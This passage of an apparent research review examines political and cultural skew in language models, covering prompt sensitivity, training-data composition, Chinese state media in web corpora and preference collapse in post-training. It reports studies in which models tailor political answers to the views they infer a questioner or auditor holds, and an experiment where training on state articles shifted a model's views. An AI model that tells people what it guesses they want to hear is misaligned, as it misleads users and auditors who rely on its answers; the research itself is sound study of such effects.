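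Without that pressure, the four OpenAI models in the experiment together gave one valid answer out of a possible 248. Most of the invalid answers the researchers examined presented arguments for both sides. The researchers then made increasingly strong demands, ending with a claim that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die if the model did not choose. Some models then chose, but the GPT-4 models almost never did.

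Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking Mistral 7B how it "perceives" the statements, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its position on the quiz's chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. But Mistral and GPT-3.5 both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings.

The two models also wrote short opinion pieces. On about a third of the statements, each model usually agreed when it chose from a list but usually disagreed when it wrote freely. Neither model did the reverse on any statement. This suggests that part of a quiz score may reflect a tendency to agree with statements regardless of which side they favour.

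In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found the same weakness in cultural tests of five leading models. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the words of an answer instead of its number, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries. They also found that predicting a cultural profile from only one or two of its dimensions worked little better than chance, for real countries as well as for models. A test of ten questions may therefore miss a good deal about a culture even when the answers are stable.

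Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above those in the United States. The original experiment forced the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison between countries. The unequal values returned when they removed the option.

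This result shows that GPT-4o does not produce such a ranking unprompted. It does not prove that the model has no preference, because any sensible developer would train a model to answer "no preference" either way. Khan and colleagues caution that their results do not make cultural tests fundamentally invalid.

### Who is asking, and what about

A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models 500 American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. By default, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. When the prompt instead presented the user as a progressive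 Democrat, the share rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent.

Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models to describe the person who was probably asking the default questions. In 94 per cent of replies, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 of the most partisan questions, they picked the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time as the one this person wanted. The researchers conclude that political tests partly measure models' tendency to give the answers they infer the tester wants.

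That may be right, but the models' own explanations are weak evidence, because a model's stated reasons can differ from the process that produced its answer. The shift could also be lopsided for a simpler reason, which is that answers that already lean left have more room to move right. Most users never mention their party, so the default lean still matters to them. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this lean is real, but they don't accept that one prompt can show how a model will treat everybody.

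Measured bias can depend as much on the type of question as on the person asking. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), 66 models answered a Swiss election questionnaire, and all of them fell to the left of the average member of parliament. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and had them vote yes or no. The eight models that answered both sets of questions agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

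Grok voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. This pattern resembles the preference for existing policy that the Waterloo researchers found in climate advice. A model that rejects most proposals would look conservative on a questionnaire with mostly progressive ones.

Barmettler's comparison has two weaknesses. The questionnaire offered four answers and the referendums only two, which alone could change how closely a model matched each party. The referendums had also taken place already, and the prompts gave their dates, so some models may have recalled the results from their training text. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side 98 per cent of the time, which makes this a serious possibility.

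Letting models write freely does not remove these problems. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared ten models' multiple-choice and open-ended answers. Changing a question's terminology usually affected the multiple-choice answers more, while changing its premise usually affected the open-ended answers more.

Some political results are less fragile. Barmettler cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90 per cent of the variation in political scores, while phrasing explained less than 2 per cent. Comparisons between models may therefore be more reliable on some political tests than on the cultural map.

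### Tests closer to ordinary use

If the lean existed only in artificial quizzes, it should disappear when people use chatbots normally. Röttger and several of the same colleagues tested this in *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). They combined 3,916 templates for writing tasks from real users' requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues, and ran a large sample of the resulting prompts on eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

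Each model had a consistent stance on more than 70 per cent of the issues, even though the prompts gave no opinion. A stance was consistent if the model took it in at least half of its texts on an issue. The figure overstates how often the models took sides, because "neutral" counted as a stance. GPT-4o-mini had a consistent stance on 180 issues but took a side on only 111 of them. The issues also included domestic violence and white supremacy, which few people would want a chatbot to discuss neutrally.

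On the 20 issues with data on voters' opinions, all eight models' stances were much closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. The models' stances were very similar to one another on most issues. Random effects of wording would tend to cancel out over so many requests, and they would not push eight models in the same direction.

Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer also avoided quizzes when they studied the slant that users see in chatbots. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

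Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Their agreement matters because people usually notice bias against their own side more readily. Users rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, four times as slanted as Google's. xAI's models came second, despite Elon Musk's campaign against "woke" chatbots. Users' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

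These ratings measure what Americans perceive. As Hall acknowledges, users may rate a correct answer as slanted or an incorrect but neutral-sounding answer as fair. A chatbot could improve its score by expressing doubt about well-established facts.

### When one side is right

Even with a perfectly reliable test, researchers could mistake accuracy for bias. A chatbot that reports well-established findings will agree more often with the party whose voters accept them.

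Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) report the main experiment on this point in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They studied reward models, the programs that score answers during preference training. They trained base models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four collections of facts that covered science, entities described on Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw false answers, and simple everyday facts.

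The researchers then used the finished reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in length and style. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection. Larger models usually leaned further left.

Fulay and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the lean. First, the collections might have contained political claims. They searched for such claims and removed them, but these made up no more than about 2 per cent of any collection. Second, false statements might have shared a style with right-leaning ones, such as using "not" more often. To check this, they trained a much simpler program that could learn only from short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the everyday facts, which other AI models had written,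 but not on the other three collections.

According to *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, two explanations remain. Perhaps no collection of facts is completely objective, or perhaps the base models already associated truth with one side of politics and training on facts strengthened the association. In the second case, the lean would be a learned association rather than a conclusion from evidence. For example, if people who write carefully about science also tend to support trade unions, a model might learn to favour both, even though scientific facts such as those of chemistry are not evidence for supporting unions.

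The reward models leaned left most strongly on labour unions and much less on climate change, and they preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty. This pattern is hard to explain if the lean is simply accuracy, because it should then be strongest where the evidence is clearest. The experiment is also limited as evidence about chatbots, because it tested only reward models and used political statements written by GPT-3.5.

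In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. The argument about honesty is persuasive for questions such as whether vaccines work, because a chatbot could be even-handed about that only by misleading people.

But harmlessness depends on what counts as harm, which evidence alone cannot settle. Hagendorff notes that companies emphasise preventing harm and discrimination in their guidelines, and do not tell models to honour authority, loyalty or the sacred. A company could add respect for tradition to its guidelines without making its chatbot deny climate change. So the lean on such questions is inevitable only for companies that keep their current definition of harmlessness.

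Hagendorff also cites studies in which left-leaning people are on average more open to new ideas and left-wing governments reduce inequality more. Even if those averages are correct, they don't establish which side is right about a particular policy. Honest answers can also contradict views common on the left. For example, scientific reviews have found that approved genetically modified foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones, which many environmental campaigners dispute.

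The difference between facts and values also affects whether "bias" is the right word. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank five moral principles, and all seven put care and fairness ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Neuman and colleagues object to calling such a ranking a bias, because people can legitimately prioritize different principles. Their objection to the word is fair, but it does not make the ranking accurate.

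### Choosing among true facts

Many political questions combine facts and values. The death penalty raises a factual question, though a hard one, about whether executions deter murder, and a question of values about whether a state should ever execute a murderer. In the study by Westwood and colleagues, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolishing the death penalty because that "promotes fairness". Its answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and users saw it as left-leaning. A fact-checker might find no errors in such an answer, because the slant comes from what it leaves out.

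Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, measured this kind of slant in chatbots that answer from news articles. They assembled 1,907 questions, each with three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. A model first answered each question from one article at a time, and software split those answers into about 71,400 facts. The researchers' system marked about 5,200 of these as slanted, meaning that an outlet's choice to include or stress them might sway readers, even if they were true.

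Models were then given all three articles and answered the same questions. They repeated slanted facts from some sides more than from others, so supplying balanced sources did not guarantee a balanced answer. Four methods for reducing the bias worked mostly by making answers shorter, which also removed useful facts. The side the models amplified most also changed from one generation to the next. If accuracy always favoured the left, the direction should have been more stable. However, the labels are uncertain, since the five people who judged a sample of the facts agreed only moderately about which were slanted.

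A chatbot can be accurate in every sentence and still be biased, if bias means uneven treatment. Accuracy is a good defence against a charge of bias when the chatbot has stated a well-supported fact that one party dislikes. It is a weaker defence when the charge concerns which facts the chatbot included, and no defence when the charge concerns which values it put first.

Accuracy also does little to explain the Western skew, because no evidence could establish how important God should be or whether abortion is justifiable. Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as an average human being, but it answered more like a Finn, which misrepresents the average person. Ignorance of other cultures doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-4o's answers moved closer to those of most countries when the researchers named the country.

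## Does the skew come from the training text?

One possible cause of a chatbot's lean is its pretraining text. Kerche and colleagues explain their audit's rankings this way, and Meta blamed internet text for its models' left lean. But showing that the text and the model lean the same way doesn't prove that the text is the cause. If it is, changing the text should change the model's answers, and only a few experiments have tested that.

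### From a majority in the text to a default answer

Suppose that 60 of every 100 passages that pose a certain question go on to answer "yes", and the other 40 answer "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of *p*, its average error on that word is

−0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*).

The average error is lowest, at 0.67, when *p* is exactly 0.6. It would be 0.69 for a model that gave the two answers equal chances, and 0.98 for one that gave "yes" a probability of 0.9. Pretraining therefore pushes a model away from balance whenever the text is unbalanced, even if no developer wants that.

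A base model's answer depends on how often that answer appears in passages similar to its prompt, rather than in the whole collection. "Yes" might follow the same question 90 per cent of the time in sermons and 20 per cent of the time on student forums, and the model will follow whichever its prompt resembles. A chatbot's default answers are probably influenced most by writing that looks like a polite question and a helpful reply, such as advice columns. Because frequency is counted by passage rather than by person, someone who posts every day has more influence than someone who never writes online.

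The software that picks each word can then amplify the lean if it runs at a low temperature, as in Kerche and colleagues' audit. At a temperature of 1, the split stays at 60/40. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, making the split about 69/31. If the software always picks the most likely word, the split becomes 100/0. A view that 40 per cent of the passages express can thus disappear from a chatbot's answers, even though the model has learned its frequency correctly.

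People who repeat a slogan word for word can influence a chatbot's answers more than a larger number who each put their view differently. Suppose 60% of the relevant passages in the training text answer "yes", in six equally common ways that each begin with a different word, while the other 40% all answer "no" with the same phrase. Each "yes" opening then has a probability of 0.1, against 0.4 for the "no" opening, so software that always picks the most likely word will answer "no".

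### Whose writing is in the text

The developers of the leading chatbots do not publish how much of their training text is in each language, but the web gives a rough guide. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists English as the language of 49.5 per cent of websites, followed by Spanish with 6.0 per cent and German with 5.9. W3Techs put the English share at 63.6 per cent at the start of 2022 and 52.2 per cent two years later. A fall this fast probably reflects a change in how the company counts as well as a change in the web.

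Other ways of counting give very different results. OBDILCI, a research group that studies languages online, counts pages instead of sites and estimates that 20 per cent of pages are in English and 19 per cent in Chinese. But for the million most visited sites, it puts English at 22 per cent and Chinese at under 3. A collection that started from popular sites would therefore contain far less Chinese than one that sampled the whole web.

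Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of billions of web pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each had less than 0.1 per cent of the pages in the August 2026 crawl. It gives speaker numbers for only seven, so the total in its title is rough. Common Crawl acknowledges an "overrepresentation of English-language content", and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses for it to collect.

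A page in English does not necessarily express English or American values, since people in Lagos and Delhi also write in English. But developers' filters can remove pages from places like these. *AboutMe* (2024) used the pages on which people describe themselves to work out who had written a large number of websites, then ran ten filters over those sites. Some filters discarded English pages from countries where English is not the main language, because they were designed for pages in only one language. The filters also removed websites by people in some occupations more often than in others.

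*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes the usual quality filter as a small program that learns to distinguish trusted sources from ordinary web pages and keeps the pages that resemble the trusted ones. OpenAI trained one for GPT-3, using sources such as Wikipedia as examples of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues tested a copy on text from American schools and found that it favored writing from larger, urban and wealthier schools, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) concludes that quality filtering carries "an implied judgment of preferred values".

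Filters can also disadvantage a dialect. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined 16 filters and found African American Language better represented in the unfiltered part of C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Filters like these could skew the training text towards educated and well-off people within a single country, which is part of what "WEIRD" means. None of these studies trained a chatbot with and without the filter to see whether its values changed.

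### Counting left and right

Political content is easier to count than cultural assumptions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, updated 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three models whose developers have released their training text. The team drew random samples of about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each collection, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models then classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

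| Collection | What developers used it for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | Most of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino3 | The last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2's pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
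| The Pile | Pythia's pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning examples | OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | OLMo 3's preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, and the gap was widest in the fine-tuning examples that OLMo 3's developers assembled after pretraining. "Left" here means the American left, because the instructions to the two models defined it as a clear bias towards "Democratic/progressive viewpoints". Left-leaning documents often concerned racial and sexual minorities, renewable energy or affordable housing, while right-leaning ones dealt more with markets, taxes, Christianity and guns.

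Quality filters do not seem to have caused this imbalance. RefinedWeb uses no quality filter and relies on removing duplicates, yet it leans further left than Dolma3 or the more heavily filtered Dolmino3. The collections differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that filtering moves text to the right.

The researchers tested their method on news articles that people had already labelled. It recognised 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, mostly because it mistook left-leaning articles for neutral ones. If it made the same mistakes on training text, the real imbalance would be larger than the table shows.

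But about 39 per cent of the test articles were neutral, compared with 94 per cent of the documents in the Dolma3 sample. If the method wrongly labelled just 1 per cent of the sample's neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would account for about 4,500 of the 18,196 documents it labelled left-leaning. The method did better on a second test, which used documents from the training text itself, but that test included no neutral documents and so could not measure how often the method mislabels them.

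Ceron and colleagues also checked which news outlets the political documents came from. In the three collections that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 per cent of the documents that came from the 94 outlets on their list. That agrees with the main result, but 74 of those outlets, or 79 per cent, counted as left-leaning. The result therefore reflects the popular American news sites on the list more than the rest of the web.

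### What the correlation of 0.88 means

The researchers then compared the stances of the text and the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They scored each collection's stance on an issue as (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents that support a policy and *O* the number that oppose it. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59. To score the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one about free childcare. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement, 30 times each, and averaged its answers on the same scale from −1 to 1.

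The correlation between the text's scores and the model's scores averaged 0.88, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions, so the lean did not begin with post-training.

That is a strong relationship, but each correlation uses only eight issues, and five of the seven pairs in the average involve versions of OLMo 3. Many of Pythia's answers were unusable, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its correlation runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be zero. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as "associative rather than causal".

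The stances in the four pretraining collections are nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon2 would therefore probably match Pythia's training text about as well as its own, so the comparison cannot show that a model's views depend on which text it received. Correlation also does not measure how far apart the stances are, so a model twice as far left as its text on every issue would still correlate perfectly with it.

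### Training on partisan text

A better test is to train the same model on different texts. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, the study behind Park's remark that no language model can be entirely free from political bias. They continued pretraining two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, each from news sites and from Reddit. They first removed posts that a program classified as hate speech.

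Because RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of holding a conversation, the researchers gave it statements from the Political Compass Test followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". Left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in its own direction. The largest shift they report came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 on the conservative side of the social scale (−10 to 10) to 3.03 on the liberal side.

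Most of the other shifts were small. Reddit text moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.60 points on the social scale, and news text moved it by 0.64. Training on more text and for more passes did not push the model to either extreme. Feng and colleagues infer that the lean from a model's pretraining is hard to change, perhaps because pretraining used so much more text than they added.

The added text also affected how well the models detected hate speech. After further training for that task, the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored about two points lower at detecting attacks on Black people than the version trained on left-leaning news. Right-leaning news improved detection of attacks on Christians by a similar amount.

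This is direct evidence that text can cause a lean, since the researchers changed the text and kept the starting model the same. But both models are tiny by present standards, and neither was trained as an assistant. Röttger and colleagues also later found that the quiz's results depend heavily on wording.

### State media in the training text

The largest investigation of how training text affects political answers is *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026). It concerns governments that control the press and combines six studies, five of them about China. China's Publicity Department writes articles that newspapers print, often without saying where they came from. The researchers had 530,694 of these scripted articles and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of President Xi Jinping.

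They first looked for this material in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. Its Chinese section has almost 190 million documents. They counted a match when a document shared enough five-word sequences with a state article that one had probably copied from the other, or both from a common source. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

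Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in place. Waight and colleagues note that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this compares copied passages with whole pages from a single site. When they searched for passages copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

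OpenAI and Anthropic could have removed such text before training, and outsiders cannot inspect their training data. So the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state articles, gave the models the first ten words of each and checked whether they produced something very close to the rest. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The companies therefore probably trained on state text, but a model can memorise state phrases without favouring the state in its answers.

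### An experiment with 6,400 articles

To test the effect on a model's views, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose original training text contained very little Chinese. One version received scripted articles, another received unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third received ordinary Chinese web pages. Each version then received the same post-training in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the versions' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training.

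After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer in Chinese that was more favourable to China's government almost 80 per cent of the time. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model called China an autocratic country. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it replied that China was a democracy whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy". The version trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still called the country autocratic.

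All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese writing in general. Scripted articles had the strongest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news about similar events. Answers in other languages, including English, changed too. The effect spread most strongly to Japanese and to Chinese in traditional characters, which share many tokens with the articles' simplified Chinese, and was weaker in Korean.

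The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much, so many slight differences could produce it. The experiment also gave the state articles an advantage, because models are more strongly affected by what they learn last and these articles came after all the original pretraining. In a commercial model, such articles would be scattered among trillions of other words. Waight and colleagues got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, but they say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

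### The same question in two languages

If state articles influence commercial models mainly through Chinese, those models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine assistants could not tell the original language. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time for other questions, which is close to chance.

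Language models acting as judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the larger gap. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

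Törnberg and Schimmel found that models adjust their political answers to the person who seems to be asking, which could also explain the gap. A model might answer a question in Chinese as if the user would like to hear good things about China. That tendency could come from post-training. The Llama experiment shows that state media text can produce such a gap, but not how much of the gap in GPT or Claude it explains.

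The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway, that each contain at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to governments in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, models gave similar answers in both languages or were slightly more critical in the local one.

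Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and more democratic, and their people may simply write differently about politics. Waight and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that models are more positive about every government in some languages. When they asked about China and the United States in the same 37 languages, the pattern disappeared. The original pattern also held when they used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison instead of English. They accept that no single study is conclusive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six.

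### The repeat on newer models

The *Nature* paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it was published, companies had retired most of the models it tested. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on newer models, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. *Model Audit*, on the study's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

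The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer won only 59 per cent of the comparisons about China, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. For instance, they described the political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". A small gap between languages can therefore mean that a model is one-sided in both.

The test of 37 countries also gave the same result, according to *Cross-National Audit*, but the researchers had changed how they handled refusals. In the original study, a refusal usually counted as the less favourable answer, whereas the repeat dropped any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions about the 37 countries and GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5 per cent, so DeepSeek's result leaves out much more of its behaviour.

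*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models completed more of the memorised phrases than older ones did. Part of this increase may come from an instruction to continue the text without comment, which only the newer models received. Without it, some models discussed the phrase in English instead of completing it. The comparison between state phrases and ordinary ones is more reliable because each model received the same instructions for both. Here too, the models had memorised the state phrases better.

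### How firmly the text fixes a model's views

These results support part of the structural view. It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted ChatGPT or Claude to praise the Chinese government in Chinese, and the researchers have no evidence that governments were trying to influence chatbots. State media is plentiful and free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or sue AI companies for using their articles. A developer who collects whatever text is easy to get will therefore collect a lot of state media. As chatbots write more of the text on the web, later models may also learn the leanings of earlier ones.

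Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it publishes a great deal, words its main ideas consistently, as slogans do, and uses a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere. The process does not require propaganda. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, the researchers found signs that public health advice influences models in the same way.

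The Llama experiment also suggests that a model's lean is not permanent. If training on 6,400 articles can change most of a model's answers about China, training on a different selection of text could presumably change them back. The articles had the advantage of coming last in training, which makes the experiment a weaker guide to commercial models, but a developer trying to correct a lean would have the same advantage. Feng and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since most of their partisan collections moved the models only a little. Llama 2 had also seen very little Chinese text before the new articles, so they had little to compete with. A lean established by a large amount of English text may be harder to shift.

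Ordinary decisions about data are unlikely to remove the political lean. Ceron and colleagues examined four pretraining collections from developers with different methods and found almost the same stances in all of them. A developer could, however, select text by its politics. In the Dolma3 sample of 473,837 documents, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 7,936, so discarding less than 2 per cent of the sample would make the numbers equal.

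Removing documents until the two sides have equal numbers would not necessarily make the model neutral. It would remove more writing about racial minorities and renewable energy than about guns and taxes. Nobody in these studies has tried it on a full-sized model, because training one from scratch is so expensive. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend equal numbers, but they want developers to publish what their training collections contain so that outsiders can trace a model's views to their source.

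A lean in the training text need not reach the finished chatbot on every subject. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models in English and in traditional Chinese characters. Fifteen took different positions in the two languages, but GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 had perfect scores in both, even though OpenAI's training text almost certainly contains Chinese state media. However, ten questions are few, and newer GPT models still favoured China's leaders in Chinese when Waight and colleagues repeated their test.

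The evidence that training text is the cause is weakest for the Western skew. Ceron and colleagues counted political positions, Feng and colleagues used a political quiz, and Waight and colleagues asked about governments. None of them measured values such as obedience to parents or the importance of God. English text and selective filters are a plausible cause of the Western skew. A direct test would ask the ten questions behind the cultural map to two models that differed only in their training text, such as one trained on Swedish writing and one on Saudi writing.

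## Does training after pretraining create the skew or strengthen it?

Post-training teaches a base model, which can write in many voices, to write as one assistant. It could create a skew, or it could strengthen or reduce one the base model already had. Several teams have tested this by comparing models before and after post-training. There is also a mathematical reason to expect preference training to exaggerate whatever most raters prefer.

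### From a modest majority to near-uniform answers

The formula discussed with Resnik's argument reaches its optimum when each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability × e^(*r*/β). Here *r* is the answer's score, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the result of supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose raters compare two pieces of advice about a difficult mother, and 60 per cent prefer A (share your feelings) to B (defer to her). A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the odds of A after training are e^(0.405/β) to 1. With β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the chatbot gives A 60 per cent of the time, as often as raters prefer it. With β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives A 98 per cent of the time.

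The table shows how often the chatbot gives A after training from other starting points, with the same raters.

| A's share before preference training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

The starting model's lean mostly survives when β is large, but the raters' majority view takes over as β shrinks. A developer who started from 10 per cent could reach the raters' 60 per cent with a β of about 0.16, but other questions would need different values, and one β normally applies to them all.

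In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that β, the weight on keeping the model close to its starting point, is usually between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice. They prove that if a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers and raters split 80/20 between them, training with β = 0.1 makes it give the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". They show that the distortion persists even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, so collecting more ratings would not fix it.

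Both papers attribute the collapse to the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising the average score, and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. That explanation seems better, because without the penalty a 51 per cent majority would be enough to make the chatbot give A every time. In either case, developers could change the formula that causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues add a separate reward for variety, which in theory can reproduce the raters' split exactly, but answer quality begins to fall before the model reaches that split.

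The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the raters exactly and that training continues to the optimum. Developers may stop earlier, which leaves the model closer to where it started. The calculation also treats disagreement among raters as a real difference of opinion. In one widely used dataset, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, but Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. Following the majority is sensible when some raters have misread an answer, but harder to defend when they disagree about values, such as what children owe their parents.

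### Whether real models lose minority views

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found an early sign of this narrowing. Models trained on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the models also often put more than 99 per cent of their probability on a single opinion.

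The models in that study are long out of date, but *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to 15 newer ones. A score of 100 per cent means that a model's spread of answers matches the public's exactly. The researchers obtained each model's spread in different ways, such as asking it the same question five times or asking it to estimate what share of people would choose each option. For the strongest model in each of five families, the average score on the World Values Survey was 54 per cent with repeated answers and 75 per cent with estimates. On the American polls, the averages were 72.5 and 83.5 per cent.

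Models can therefore estimate a wider range of opinion than their own answers show. Part of the gap arises because five answers can show the spread of opinion only roughly. But a failure to learn minority views cannot fully explain it, since a model that had never learned those views could not include them in its estimates.

These were finished chatbots, so the results do not show which stage of training narrowed their answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families during post-training. They asked the models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, adapting the questions from prompts by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic.

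Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the training examples. WildChat is a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers or refused. Training the smallest Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. A developer who trains on conversations with another company's chatbot may therefore copy that chatbot's way of answering political questions without intending to.

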